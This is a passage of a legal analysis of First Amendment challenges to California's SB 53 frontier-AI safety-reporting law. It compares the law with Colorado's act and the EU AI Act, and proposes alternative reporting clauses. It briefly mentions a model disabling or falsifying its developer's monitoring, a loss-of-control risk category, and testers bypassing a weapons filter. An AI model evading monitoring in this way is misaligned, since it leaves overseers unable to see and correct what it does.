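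Under *Moody*, a court must first determine which activities, by which companies, a law regulates. It must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with the rest. The law is invalid on its face only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial in relation to the legitimate ones. A challenger that attacked all of SB 53 would therefore have to account for the release dates, the language lists and the whistleblower rules as well as the risk summaries. Few judges would find that most of those applications violate the First Amendment.

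A facial challenge to one clause is more promising, but it depends on how uniformly the clause affects developers. Suppose ten developers have to summarize their assessments. Eight only ran tests and measured the results, while two ended their assessments with predictions about attackers. Even if the state could not make those two publish their predictions, a court might find that two out of ten is too few to strike down the clause for everyone. The Supreme Court has not set a fixed proportion that would be enough. The two developers would do better to challenge the clause only as it applies to them.

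The Ninth Circuit applied *Moody* in this way in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. It upheld the injunction against the children's impact assessments because every covered business had to give an opinion on harmful content, so the constitutional problem was the same each time. It lifted the injunction against most of the act's other provisions because the trial judge had not examined their full range of applications. In SB 53, the requirement to explain why an incident qualifies as critical is most like the impact assessments, since every developer that files a report must provide that explanation.

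A successful facial challenge may not protect every company immediately. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. An injunction won by one developer might protect only that developer until an appeals court ruling bound other judges. If a trade association won the injunction, it could cover the association's members.

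### What would survive

A state or federal court that struck down part of SB 53 would apply California's severability rule. The rest of the law would survive only if it made grammatical sense and worked without the invalid part, and if the legislature would have enacted it alone. A severability clause like the one in SB 53 creates a presumption that the legislature would have done so.

A court could easily remove the risk summaries. A large developer would still have to publish its framework and the seven basic facts about each model. A court could also cut the duty to publish the framework and leave the rest of the statutory sentence, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" one. The company would then have a binding safety plan that the public could not read. The Attorney General would have a hard time enforcing it, because the act does not require developers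 to file the framework with the state.

The whistleblower protections are the provisions most likely to survive. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, when the bill contained no publication duties. That vote is unusually direct evidence that at least one chamber wanted the protections for their own sake.

A ruling against the definition would affect much more of the law, since the frameworks, the risk summaries, part of the incident reports and much of the whistleblower section depend on it. But a definition does not compel anyone to speak until another clause uses it. A court would therefore be more likely to block a particular duty, or one category such as loss of control, than to strike down the whole definition.

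### The federal government's position

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of such laws. The list had to include at least the laws that make models alter truthful outputs, or that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. The order also directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. States with listed laws risk losing some federal broadband money.

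The order does not invalidate SB 53. A president cannot override a state statute without authority from Congress, and a Commerce Department finding about the First Amendment does not bind a court. The federal government would also have difficulty suing on a developer's behalf, because the right against compelled speech belongs to the developer. The order lists more natural grounds for a federal suit, such as interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations. The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three safety-report laws since the order.

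The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state laws. It therefore does not reject compulsory AI reporting as such. A federal standard would face the same First Amendment tests, so the federal government could not easily argue that every duty to report on AI models is unconstitutional.

### Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination

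The executive order criticized one state law by name, a Colorado statute on "algorithmic discrimination", and xAI sued over it four months later. The law, SB 24-205, requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from this discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It also requires disclosures and impact assessments. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes the complaint, which xAI filed on April 9, 2026.

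xAI made two First Amendment arguments. It claimed that the law would force it to change the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit Colorado's views, and that the required disclosures about reducing bias favored a viewpoint. It relied on *Moody* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. xAI also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado, that its key terms were too vague, and that it violated equal protection.

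The equal protection claim is the most direct challenge to the definition. Colorado's definition exempts unequal treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so the same practice can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. xAI could cite this exemption as proof that the state had taken a side. That argument is harder to reconcile with xAI's vagueness claim, in which it argues that "algorithmic discrimination" is undefined.

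SB 53's definition contains no comparable exception for a favored cause, and the act does not tell a developer how its model should answer. A challenger could reuse xAI's vagueness argument against words such as "material". It could also use the interstate commerce argument against New York or Illinois, but xAI, based in Palo Alto, would struggle to argue that California was regulating a distant company. The interstate commerce argument also became harder to make when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

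The Colorado case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the state's definition compels a viewpoint. A state can avoid such a ruling by rewriting its law, so a developer that challenges a definition may get it changed without setting a precedent. In Colorado, a working group convened by Governor Polis had proposed an amendment in March 2026, before xAI sued.

### Federal bills on catastrophic risk

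Some members of Congress want a duty much like California's. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan pair of House members has proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would instead require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation program before release.

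California could cite the House draft as evidence that reporting on catastrophic risk is not a partisan idea, which would help it argue that the subject is uncontroversial. But if Congress passed the draft, the state might no longer be able to enforce SB 53 at all. A developer that objected to the term would then have to bring the same First Amendment claim against the federal law.

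## The same duty under European Union law

Developers that sell their models in Europe already work under a second government-defined term, "systemic risk", in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce that risk. This duty requires more judgment from developers than California's SB 53 does, but it would probably be easier to defend in court, because European judges weigh companies' speech claims differently and most of the reporting goes to a regulator.

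### What "systemic risk" covers

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

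Unlike SB 53's definition, the European one contains no figures for deaths or property damage and does not require a single incident. Suppose thousands of employers used one model to screen job applicants, and it wrongly rejected people over 50. SB 53 would not apply, but a European regulator could at least argue that the harm was systemic. An American court would probably find the phrase "the society as a whole" harder to accept than a count of deaths, because people disagree about what harms society, much as they disagree about what counts as hate speech.

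European law also applies the term "systemic risk" to the model itself. Article 51, as quoted by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has high-impact capabilities. The act classifies such a model as a model "with systemic risk" because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. A model can therefore receive the label before anyone has tested it for a specific danger. California's SB 53 uses the neutral term "frontier model" for models above its threshold.

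A provider can dispute the classification by arguing that its model, despite its capabilities, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics (EY, 2025). The European Commission then decides. A provider that loses must assess risks that it told the Commission do not exist. But the act requires the Commission, not the provider, to publish the list of classified models. The provider's position resembles Barry Keene's in *Meese*, since the government has applied an unwelcome category to its product without making the provider repeat it.

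### The framework and the Model Report

The Code of Practice turns the act's brief duties into procedures. Providers do not have to follow it and may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act's duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and under the timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. The Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models are in the systemic-risk class.

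*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, in which the provider defines its own tiers of risk, as a developer may in California. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must justify its tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. SB 53 does not require such a forecast.

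The second document is a Model Report, which a provider gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting a model on the market. California accepts summaries, but a Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though a rating such as "moderate" can be enough. It must also give a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail.

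The Code allows a provider to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, so the provider has to justify that judgment in its report on every released model. In the earlier example, testers got past a developer's nerve-agent filter in 12 of 1,000 attempts. SB 53 would require the developer to summarize that result. Under the Code, it would also have to explain why a 1.2 percent failure rate is acceptable and what margin it left for attackers more skilled than its testers.

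Most of this information stays with officials. A provider that signs the Code must give the AI Office access to its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU confidentiality rules cover what it submits. The chapter calls for a public summary of the framework and the Model Report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the provider can remove sensitive commercial information. The provider must also publish the criteria it uses to choose independent evaluators who test the model after release.

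The Code requires a provider to include available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report, but specifies that including them does not imply endorsement. A similar clause would resolve part of the objection to the Illinois audit duty. In the Code's recitals, however, signatories "recognise the important role of the Precautionary Principle", which allows officials to act against a serious risk before the science is settled. A company that signs therefore puts its name to a contested policy position. The Code does not compel this statement, because signing is voluntary. If a state required American developers to sign such a sentence, they would have a claim much closer to *Barnette* than any they have under SB 53.

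### Meta's refusal to sign

In July 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Neither reason is an objection to the term "systemic risk" or to expressing a regulator's opinion. Refusing to sign frees Meta from the Code's procedures but not from the term, which is defined in the act. Meta must still show that it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

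Other companies were more willing to sign. OpenAI said it would, and considered the Code a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would likely sign, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Several European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay of the act, which the Commission refused. xAI, which has sued over AI laws in California and Colorado, signed only the safety and security chapter, which focuses on systemic risk.

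No provider appears to have objected publicly that the term compels an opinion. Providers may be content because they can set their own tiers. They may also have concluded that the argument would be weaker in Europe than in California.

### Proportionality under the Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Under Article 52(1), a law may limit these freedoms if it leaves their essence intact, serves a recognized public interest or protects other people's rights, and is proportionate. A proportionate measure is suited to its aim, is the least burdensome suitable option, and does not impose disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. These requirements resemble parts of the American tests, but European judges do not first have to place the speech in a category that largely decides the case.

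In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to mineral water. French officials had ordered the seller of two sparkling waters to remove low-salt claims. One label stated that Saint-Yorre contained only 0.53 grams of salt per liter, less than milk. That was accurate if "salt" meant table salt, but most of the sodium in the water came from sodium bicarbonate. EU rules counted sodium in every form and allowed low-sodium claims only below 20 milligrams of sodium per liter.

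The judges accepted that the labels were protected expression and that the ban interfered with it, but upheld the ban. They reasoned that an accurate claim about table salt could still mislead shoppers about total sodium. Scientists were unsure whether sodium bicarbonate raises blood pressure as table salt does, but the judges let the legislature act on a risk that nobody could rule out. They also gave the legislature broad discretion because the subject involved political, economic and social choices.

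In the glyphosate case, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit counted scientific doubt against the state. The comparison is imperfect because California made sellers give a warning, whereas the EU stopped Neptune from making a claim. *Neptune Distribution* is closer to SB 53's rule against misleading statements. A developer that writes "no catastrophic risk" using its own definition is doing roughly what Neptune did with "salt", and a European court would probably side with the regulator if the phrase misled readers.

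In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a 2014 directive that required warnings with text and a color photograph on 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs, and banned promotional claims on the packs even if they were accurate. The Court reviewed the ban under Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and held that protecting health outweighed the companies' commercial interests. It reviewed the warnings only for proportionality, asking whether they were manifestly inappropriate or went manifestly too far, and upheld them. The English court that referred the case had framed its question about the warnings in those terms, so the Court of Justice did not decide whether a compulsory warning limits freedom of expression.

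The Court of Justice of the European Union also upheld a duty to print plain facts in *Lidl v Freistaat Sachsen* (2016). The rule required the supermarket chain to put the total price and the price per unit of weight on package labels, and the court tested it against the freedom to conduct a business. The test scores in a Model Report are more like those prices than like a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette pack.

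A provider could still argue that its case is different. The judges in *Philip Morris Brands* noted that the legislature's discretion depends partly on the activity it regulates, and that the tobacco companies wanted to spread information for commercial purposes. A provider's view of whether AI endangers society is arguably part of a public debate, which would justify closer review. The harm from smoking was also proven, while the harm from advanced AI is largely forecast. The precautionary reasoning in *Neptune Distribution* helps the EU defend regulating an uncertain harm, but it does not address the argument about public debate.

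### Whose opinion is on the cigarette pack?

In *BVerfGE 95, 173* (1997), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked whose opinion a required warning expressed. Five tobacco companies had challenged a rule that made them print "Smoking causes cancer" or "Smoking causes heart and vascular disease" on their packs. The words "The EC Health Ministers:" had to appear before each warning, meaning the ministers of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. Tobacco Control Laws' English summary, *Tobacco Company A, et al. v. Federal Republic of Germany* (1997), attributes the warnings to the German government, but the packs attributed them to the ministers.

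The companies argued that freedom of opinion includes the freedom not to express one, and that many customers would assume the manufacturer at least partly agreed with the warning. The judges held that the rule did not affect freedom of opinion, because buyers could see that the warning expressed someone else's view and that every pack had to carry it. The companies' own survey weakened their case, since about 90 percent of smokers thought manufacturers had nothing to do with the content. The judges reviewed the rule as a limit on the freedom to practice an occupation, and upheld it because the science was settled and a warning was less restrictive than an advertising ban.

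The German judges also wrote that freedom of opinion would be at stake if buyers could attribute the warning to the manufacturer, because the company would have to spread another's opinion as its own. A Model Report is in the provider's name, so the provider could rely on this reasoning if the AI Office made it replace "we judge this risk acceptable" with a conclusion the Office chose, much as the Texas booksellers objected to corrected ratings. The provider could not object on this ground to reporting its own conclusion. In a challenge to the AI Act, the German ruling would be persuasive at most, since the judges based their review on a German statute and a provider would rely mainly on the EU Charter.

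### Why an American court might decide differently

An American court would be less willing to accept a warning simply because readers know it comes from the government. George Maynard won *Wooley* even though nobody could have thought he wrote "Live Free or Die". The German approach is closer to Justice Rehnquist's dissent in that case.

The duty to produce a Model Report would also be harder to defend in the Ninth Circuit than under the Charter. A judge there who followed *Sanchez* would probably uphold the duty to report test results but not the duty to make forecasts and justify the risk as acceptable. A European judge could review the whole report for proportionality and would probably uphold it, because the courts gave legislators discretion in the tobacco and mineral water cases. No court appears to have ruled on the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, so this too is a prediction by analogy.

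The outcome could depend most on the type of risk. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation" of people's beliefs or behavior. SB 53 has no equivalent of the last. To assess it, a provider must decide when persuasion becomes harmful, which is close to the judgment about lawful speech that the Ninth Circuit refused to let California demand in *NetChoice*.

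In Europe, having companies send their reports to a regulator instead of the public should help the regulator's legal case, because a confidential filing intrudes less on what a company tells the public and the AI Office needs the information for supervision. In the Ninth Circuit, it would help little after *NetChoice* and could make the report harder to defend as commercial speech.

Compliance in Europe could nevertheless affect a lawsuit in California. A developer that already gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report would struggle to show that a shorter summary for Californians is unduly burdensome. But complying with European law does not waive the developer's First Amendment rights, so it could still argue that California may not compel the parts of the summary that express an opinion.

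## Drafting a reporting duty that leaves the developer its own words

A legislature that carefully chooses what a reporting clause requires the developer to write can settle much of the First Amendment dispute before anyone sues. Differently worded duties could give the public the same test results, but a court would find some much easier to uphold than others. Most wordings that protect the developer also have a drawback for the public, usually less detail or reports that are harder to compare across companies.

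### One duty in three versions

Consider again the developer whose model gave people useful help in making a chemical weapon that could kill about 200 people. Suppose it adds the filter that testers got past in 12 of 1,000 attempts, and honestly believes that the remaining risk is small. A state that wants the public to know about this model could write the duty in three ways:

- The verdict clause: "With each new model, a developer shall publish a statement of whether the model poses a catastrophic risk."
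- The summary clause: "With each new model, a developer shall publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, as this chapter defines it, and of their results."
- The test clause: "With each new model, a developer shall publish, in its own terms, the tests it ran for each kind of incident that this chapter lists, the results, and the safeguards in place. It shall add a table matching its terms to the chapter's."

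No state has enacted these exact words, but the summary clause closely follows SB 53.

The verdict clause is the shortest and the hardest to defend, because the developer must publish a yes or a no on the state's scale. If it writes yes, it tells customers that its product could help kill people, much as the SEC's rule made manufacturers publish an unfavorable phrase about their minerals. If it writes no, the Attorney General can point to the estimate of 200 deaths and call the answer false. The company can add an explanation, but the conflict minerals majority did not accept that a right to explain cures a compelled phrase. Either answer is also a forecast, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to compelled forecasts in its climate-risk ruling.

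The main argument for the verdict clause is that it makes companies easier to compare, since they all have to answer the same question. But the word "material" leaves room for judgment, so two companies with identical results could publish opposite answers. A customer might then think one company's model is safer when the companies had only received different legal advice.

The summary clause doesn't require the developer to say whether the risk is catastrophic. The definition determines only that the chemical weapons tests belong in the report, and the developer can describe those tests, the filter and the 12 successful attempts in its own words. But the clause also covers "results", so if the developer's assessment ended with the opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable, the clause arguably requires it to publish that opinion.

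The test clause leaves out both the loaded term and the conclusion, but two parts of it need careful drafting. The first is the list of incidents, which is too broad without a size threshold. SB 53's definition, for example, includes unsupervised conduct that would be theft if a human did it. Without the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, that item would cover a shopping assistant that wrongly kept a $20 refund, and the state would struggle to explain why the public needs a report on it.

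The matching table could also be challenged as compelled speech. The *X Corp.* panel objected that AB 587 made each platform "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State", as quoted in Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*. A developer would argue that the table does the same to its safety tests. The state could reply that a row matching "nerve-agent test" to "paragraph (A)" only shows readers where to look. A drafter can strengthen that reply by letting the developer cite paragraph numbers and providing that a match is not an admission about the danger. Alternatively, an agency could prepare the table from the published report.

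| | Verdict clause | Summary clause | Test clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What this developer would publish | "Yes" or "no", with any explanation it adds | The weapons assessment, the 12 successes in 1,000 attempts, and any conclusion the assessment reached | The same test and score, the filter, and a table row |
| Most threatening precedent | *NAM v. SEC*; the climate-risk ruling | The climate-risk ruling, for the conclusion | *X Corp.*, for the table |
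| Likely outcome in the Ninth Circuit | Probably unconstitutional | Factual parts probably stand; conclusions are doubtful | Most likely of the three to stand |
| What readers may not get | The evidence | Results in a comparable form | The developer's overall judgment |

### Advice to legislators

In June 2026, five months before the climate ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to define public disclosures so that companies report facts and do not have to make judgments. They also recommended connecting disclosures to AI products and services, and to how companies develop or use them, especially where the information helps customers evaluate a model. Finally, they advised against requiring businesses to adopt the government's framing of a contested issue or make judgments based on it.

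The test clause follows all three of these recommendations, but the verdict clause does not follow the first or last. The advice is easier to apply to training data, the main subject of the article, than to catastrophic risk. A company can list its data sources without making a judgment, but it can hardly decide which dangers to test for without some judgment about what might go wrong. A drafter can still avoid requiring the company to publish that judgment.

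The article also describes Judge Bernal's refusal to block AB 2013, which shows why the legislative record matters. He reasoned that the law's training-data summaries gave the public information relevant to comparing models on the market. xAI had cited a Senate floor analysis to argue that the law's real aim was to root out bias. Bernal rejected the argument because the language xAI cited came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute. A legislature writing a safety-report law should therefore say in its findings that the reports help the public compare products, and should leave out any claim that the industry is reckless.

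Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend. AB 587 has already had that effect on SB 53. Goldman counted at least 161 separate disclosures required by the original act, and he had warned California's legislators that courts would probably strike it down. Companies that never ran a social media platform, and any state that wants reports from them, now have to deal with the resulting opinion.

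### Using the definition only to fix the scope

The simplest protection is to use "catastrophic risk" only in the clause that sets which tests a report must cover. A drafter can add one sentence: "Nothing in this chapter requires a developer to use the term 'catastrophic risk' or to state whether a model poses one." SB 53 leaves developers this freedom in their public reports, but only because the legislature did not require the phrase. An express sentence would stop a later Attorney General from treating a report as incomplete because it used other words.

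The main drawback of letting developers use their own words is that enforcement would be harder, since officials would have to work out whether unfamiliar terms cover the required subjects. They would need staff with technical knowledge, whereas enforcing a verdict clause would only require checking for a yes or a no.

The rule against false statements should also specify whose definition governs a claim of "no catastrophic risk", which SB 53 leaves open. If a legislature provided that a statement is not false merely because the developer used its own published definition, a company could choose a definition that excludes serious risks. For example, a company that reserved "catastrophe" for events that kill a million people could truthfully deny any catastrophic risk from a model that might help to kill thousands. A reasonable compromise would protect the company's use of its own definition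 only if the definition and the relevant test results appeared beside the claim.

### A number instead of a loaded word

The legislature could also drop "catastrophic" and refer to "an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people". That phrase makes it harder to object that the state has used an emotive word to frighten the public. Judge Srinivasan presumed that even the manufacturers in the conflict minerals case would accept a definition's own words in place of the defined term.

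A numerical threshold still requires the developer to make a judgment. If it has to report only tests bearing on incidents that could kill more than 50 people, it must first estimate how many people each kind of incident could kill. The legislature can make that estimate itself by listing capabilities it considers dangerous enough, such as expert help with a nerve agent, and requiring test results for them whatever death toll the developer expects. The developer would then not have to forecast deaths, although it might have to report some tests it considers trivial.

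Someone should also review the threshold of 50. The yearly review of definitions that SB 53 requires does not cover catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Lawmakers could change the threshold at any time, but no agency has to consider whether it still makes sense.

The act already contains simpler triggers for incident reports. For example, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and it can find out whether someone was hurt without deciding whether the risk was catastrophic. The clause on deceptive models depends on catastrophic risk, but the legislature could tie it to an observable event, such as a model disabling or falsifying its developer's monitoring outside a test. The developer would then no longer have to explain to the state why its model had become more dangerous, but the agency would probably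 receive more reports of minor episodes.

A neutral name is also less effective as a warning. A busy reader might skip a heading such as "Results for paragraph (A) incidents" but stop at one that mentioned a catastrophe. Legislators who want to alarm the public can do so in their own speeches and findings, without requiring the developer to do so in its report.

### Facts before forecasts

A drafter should put tests, scores, existing safeguards and outside evaluators in one clause and any estimate or overall judgment in another. The Ninth Circuit drew much the same line in *Sanchez*. SB 53's findings also support this separation because they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and a test score can be objective in a way that a prediction about attackers cannot.

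The loss to readers could be serious because raw scores are hard to interpret. Most people cannot tell whether a filter that fails 1.2 percent of the time is good or bad. The developer's explanation of why it accepted that rate may be the most useful part of the report, and the European Code of Practice requires a similar explanation in the report to the regulator. An American legislature could permit the explanation in the public report without requiring it, but developers would then tend to include reassuring explanations and could leave out weak ones.

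A duty to report only facts also rewards companies that test less, because they have fewer results to publish. To prevent that, a legislature could require certain tests, which would regulate conduct, and then require companies to publish the results. The state would have to decide which tests are good enough, a decision that SB 53 avoided.

A duty to give reasons may survive a compelled-speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold include the SEC's requirement that companies explain why they buy back their own stock among the disclosures that courts have upheld or reviewed under *Zauderer*. A state could cite that example to defend SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks. The comparison would be strongest if the developer could give an ordinary business reason, such as cost or a change in its products, and weakest if it had to explain its views on the future of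 AI.

### Substitute terms, disagreement and attribution

SB 53 lets developers use substitute terms because it doesn't prohibit them. A clause could make the permission explicit: "A developer may describe a test, result or safeguard in any accurate terms that a reader could match to the subjects of this chapter." The D.C. Circuit relied on a permitted synonym when it upheld the meat labels, and in *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit rejected a duty for platforms to answer in the state's categories. The act already lets developers substitute an entire reporting rule. If California's emergency agency designates a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, a developer may comply with that rule instead.

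The first disclosures under AB 2013 show the drawback. The law calls for a "high-level summary" without fixing how much detail that means. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general descriptions of their training data, OpenAI's especially so. He reasons that if the Attorney General accepts them, xAI will find it harder to prove that the law takes its trade secrets. The same leniency would help defend a safety-report law, but developers would also learn how little they have to write. A list of minimum facts, such as the number of attempts and the success rate for each test, would limit that effect without prescribing a vocabulary.

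A disagreement clause would protect a developer that thinks the state is wrong: "A developer may state that it disputes any definition, threshold or finding in this chapter, and the statement is not evidence of a violation." Such a clause does not make a duty to print a contested message constitutional, as the glyphosate ruling showed, but it does help show that a reporting duty does not require the developer to agree with the legislature. It may also reassure a company that fears the Attorney General will treat skepticism as noncompliance. A developer could use the clause to hide a bad result under pages of doubt about whether the subject matters, but requiring results to appear first, in a plain table, would make that harder.

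Attributing a statement to the state matters only if the legislature requires particular words. "California law requires this statement" shows readers that the words are the state's, and the German court relied on that point when it upheld the cigarette warnings. Under *Wooley*, however, attribution reduces confusion, but the speech is still compelled. A court may block even a required label about a product's ingredients. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring a label on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

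If a state still wants every report to include the same sentence, it should choose one that a developer could not reasonably dispute, such as "This report covers the subjects listed in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code." That sentence would help readers find comparable documents.

### Judgments to the agency, facts to the public

A legislature that wants developers' forecasts could require companies to send them confidentially to an agency and to publish only the factual results. In the example, the public would learn that testers got past the filter in 1.2 percent of attempts. The agency would also receive the estimate of 200 deaths and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is small.

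Confidentiality should lower the First Amendment risk. Customers who never see the document cannot mistake the state's term for the company's opinion, and the company does not have to join a public argument about AI. The state can also tie the duty to a specific need, such as time to prepare for an attack, which is easier to defend than a general wish to inform people. SB 53's final section already includes a finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The legislature wrote that finding to satisfy the state constitution's rule on public access to records, but lawyers could use it in a First Amendment case too.

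Courts accept many government reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* discusses campaign finance disclosures and the financial disclosures that officials make under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. But it also cites a 2022 federal ruling that a Wyoming law requiring disclosure of donations "related to" certain election advertisements was not drawn narrowly enough. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A drafter could narrow that phrase to completed assessments that informed a decision about using the model.

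Keeping the report confidential does not remove the constitutional problem, because the developer still has to write something it would rather not write, and *NetChoice* applied the First Amendment to reports that only officials would read. A confidential report is also harder to class as commercial speech, so the state could face a stricter test even though the requirement burdens speech less.

A state's promise of confidentiality may not save a disclosure requirement. California required charities to give the Attorney General the names of their major donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a freedom of association case, the Supreme Court held that requirement invalid for every charity. The evidence showed that officials rarely used the lists to begin investigations and had failed to keep some of them off the internet. A state that collects developers'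 risk judgments should therefore be able to show who reads them, how it uses them and how it keeps them secure.

SB 53 helps by limiting its internal-use reports to people who need to know. Officials can share its incident reports more widely, after they "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. A tighter clause could bind every recipient to the same secrecy.

This arrangement would leave the public knowing less. Outside researchers could not check a forecast they had not seen, and a company might give the agency a much more worried account than it gave its customers. Sokhansanj makes a similar point about SB 53's trade-secret redactions, which he calls a safety valve that may undercut some of the law's transparency. A partial remedy would require the public report to disclose that the company had submitted a forecast, but not what it was.

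### Letting the state publish its own summary

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. National Federation of Blind* (1988) supports the idea that a government should speak for itself. North Carolina required professional fundraisers, companies that charities pay to ask the public for money, to tell potential donors what percentage of their recent collections had gone to charity. The state wanted to correct the belief that charities received more than they did.

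The Court struck down the requirement. The percentage was a fact, but Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that compelled statements of fact burden protected speech just as compelled opinions do. The Court found North Carolina's interest not weighty enough and its method too burdensome. It noted that the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, and could prosecute fraud.

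Asking developers for facts helps a state mainly when the report is commercial speech. In *Riley*, the Court treated fundraisers' appeals as fully protected because they combined a request for money with advocacy for a cause. If a court decided that safety reports were not commercial, even a requirement to list test scores would face strict scrutiny.

The ruling suggests that AI developers could be required to file factual results with an agency, which would publish its own summary. The agency could write that, in California's view, a model posed a catastrophic risk, and it could use the same threshold for every company. Readers could then make many of the comparisons that are lost when developers choose their own terms. Each developer could choose whether to publish a reply.

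This arrangement still compels the filing, and *Riley* did not decide whether the fundraisers' forms were constitutional. It also needs an agency that can interpret the results soon after a model's release, because a yearly summary might describe models that customers no longer use. SB 53's yearly, anonymized incident report would not meet that need. Officials might also exaggerate a danger to win a political argument or play it down to attract investment. A developer that disliked the summary would have fewer constitutional grounds to object, as Barry Keene's loss in *Meese* shows.

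The approach creates a problem for a state that wants both documents, because a challenger will ask why developers must publish anything if an agency can inform the public by itself. The *Sanchez* majority reasoned similarly about Scope 3 reports. The legislature would need a reason for still requiring developers to publish, for example that customers need the results on the day of release, before any agency could finish its summary.

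### Duties that can fail separately

SB 53's severability clause covers invalid applications as well as invalid provisions, so a court could stop the state from enforcing a duty against one developer and leave it in force for others. The clause works better if the drafter gives each reporting duty its own paragraph. SB 53 lists "results" as a single item, though the word may cover both a score and an opinion. If the legislature listed them separately, a court could block the duty to report an opinion without rewriting the duty to report a score.

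The climate litigation shows why a general severability clause may not be enough. SB 253 has one, but it is still unsettled whether the law's other emissions duties can stand without Scope 3. If they cannot, Morrison Foerster expects California will probably lose the power to enforce the whole law while the case continues. A drafter can reduce that risk by writing each duty so that its meaning doesn't depend on another, and by adding a fallback: "If a court bars the publication of an item, the developer shall submit that item to the agency instead."

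Following *NetChoice*, a court that found an item to be compelled opinion might block the confidential fallback too. Separate paragraphs also give challengers a list of provisions to attack and can make a modest duty look enormous. Goldman counted 161 disclosures in AB 587, and he considers that number alone a strong argument that the law was unduly burdensome.

### The objection that SB 53 is already too weak

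Some advocates would resist further concessions to developers. ARI called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It complained that the act has no systematic checks on compliance, no minimum standard for companies' commitments and no mechanism for emergencies. A developer that found a serious danger in a model already on the market would have no duty under the act to reduce it, though it must follow its own framework. On ARI's reading, a company could publish that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

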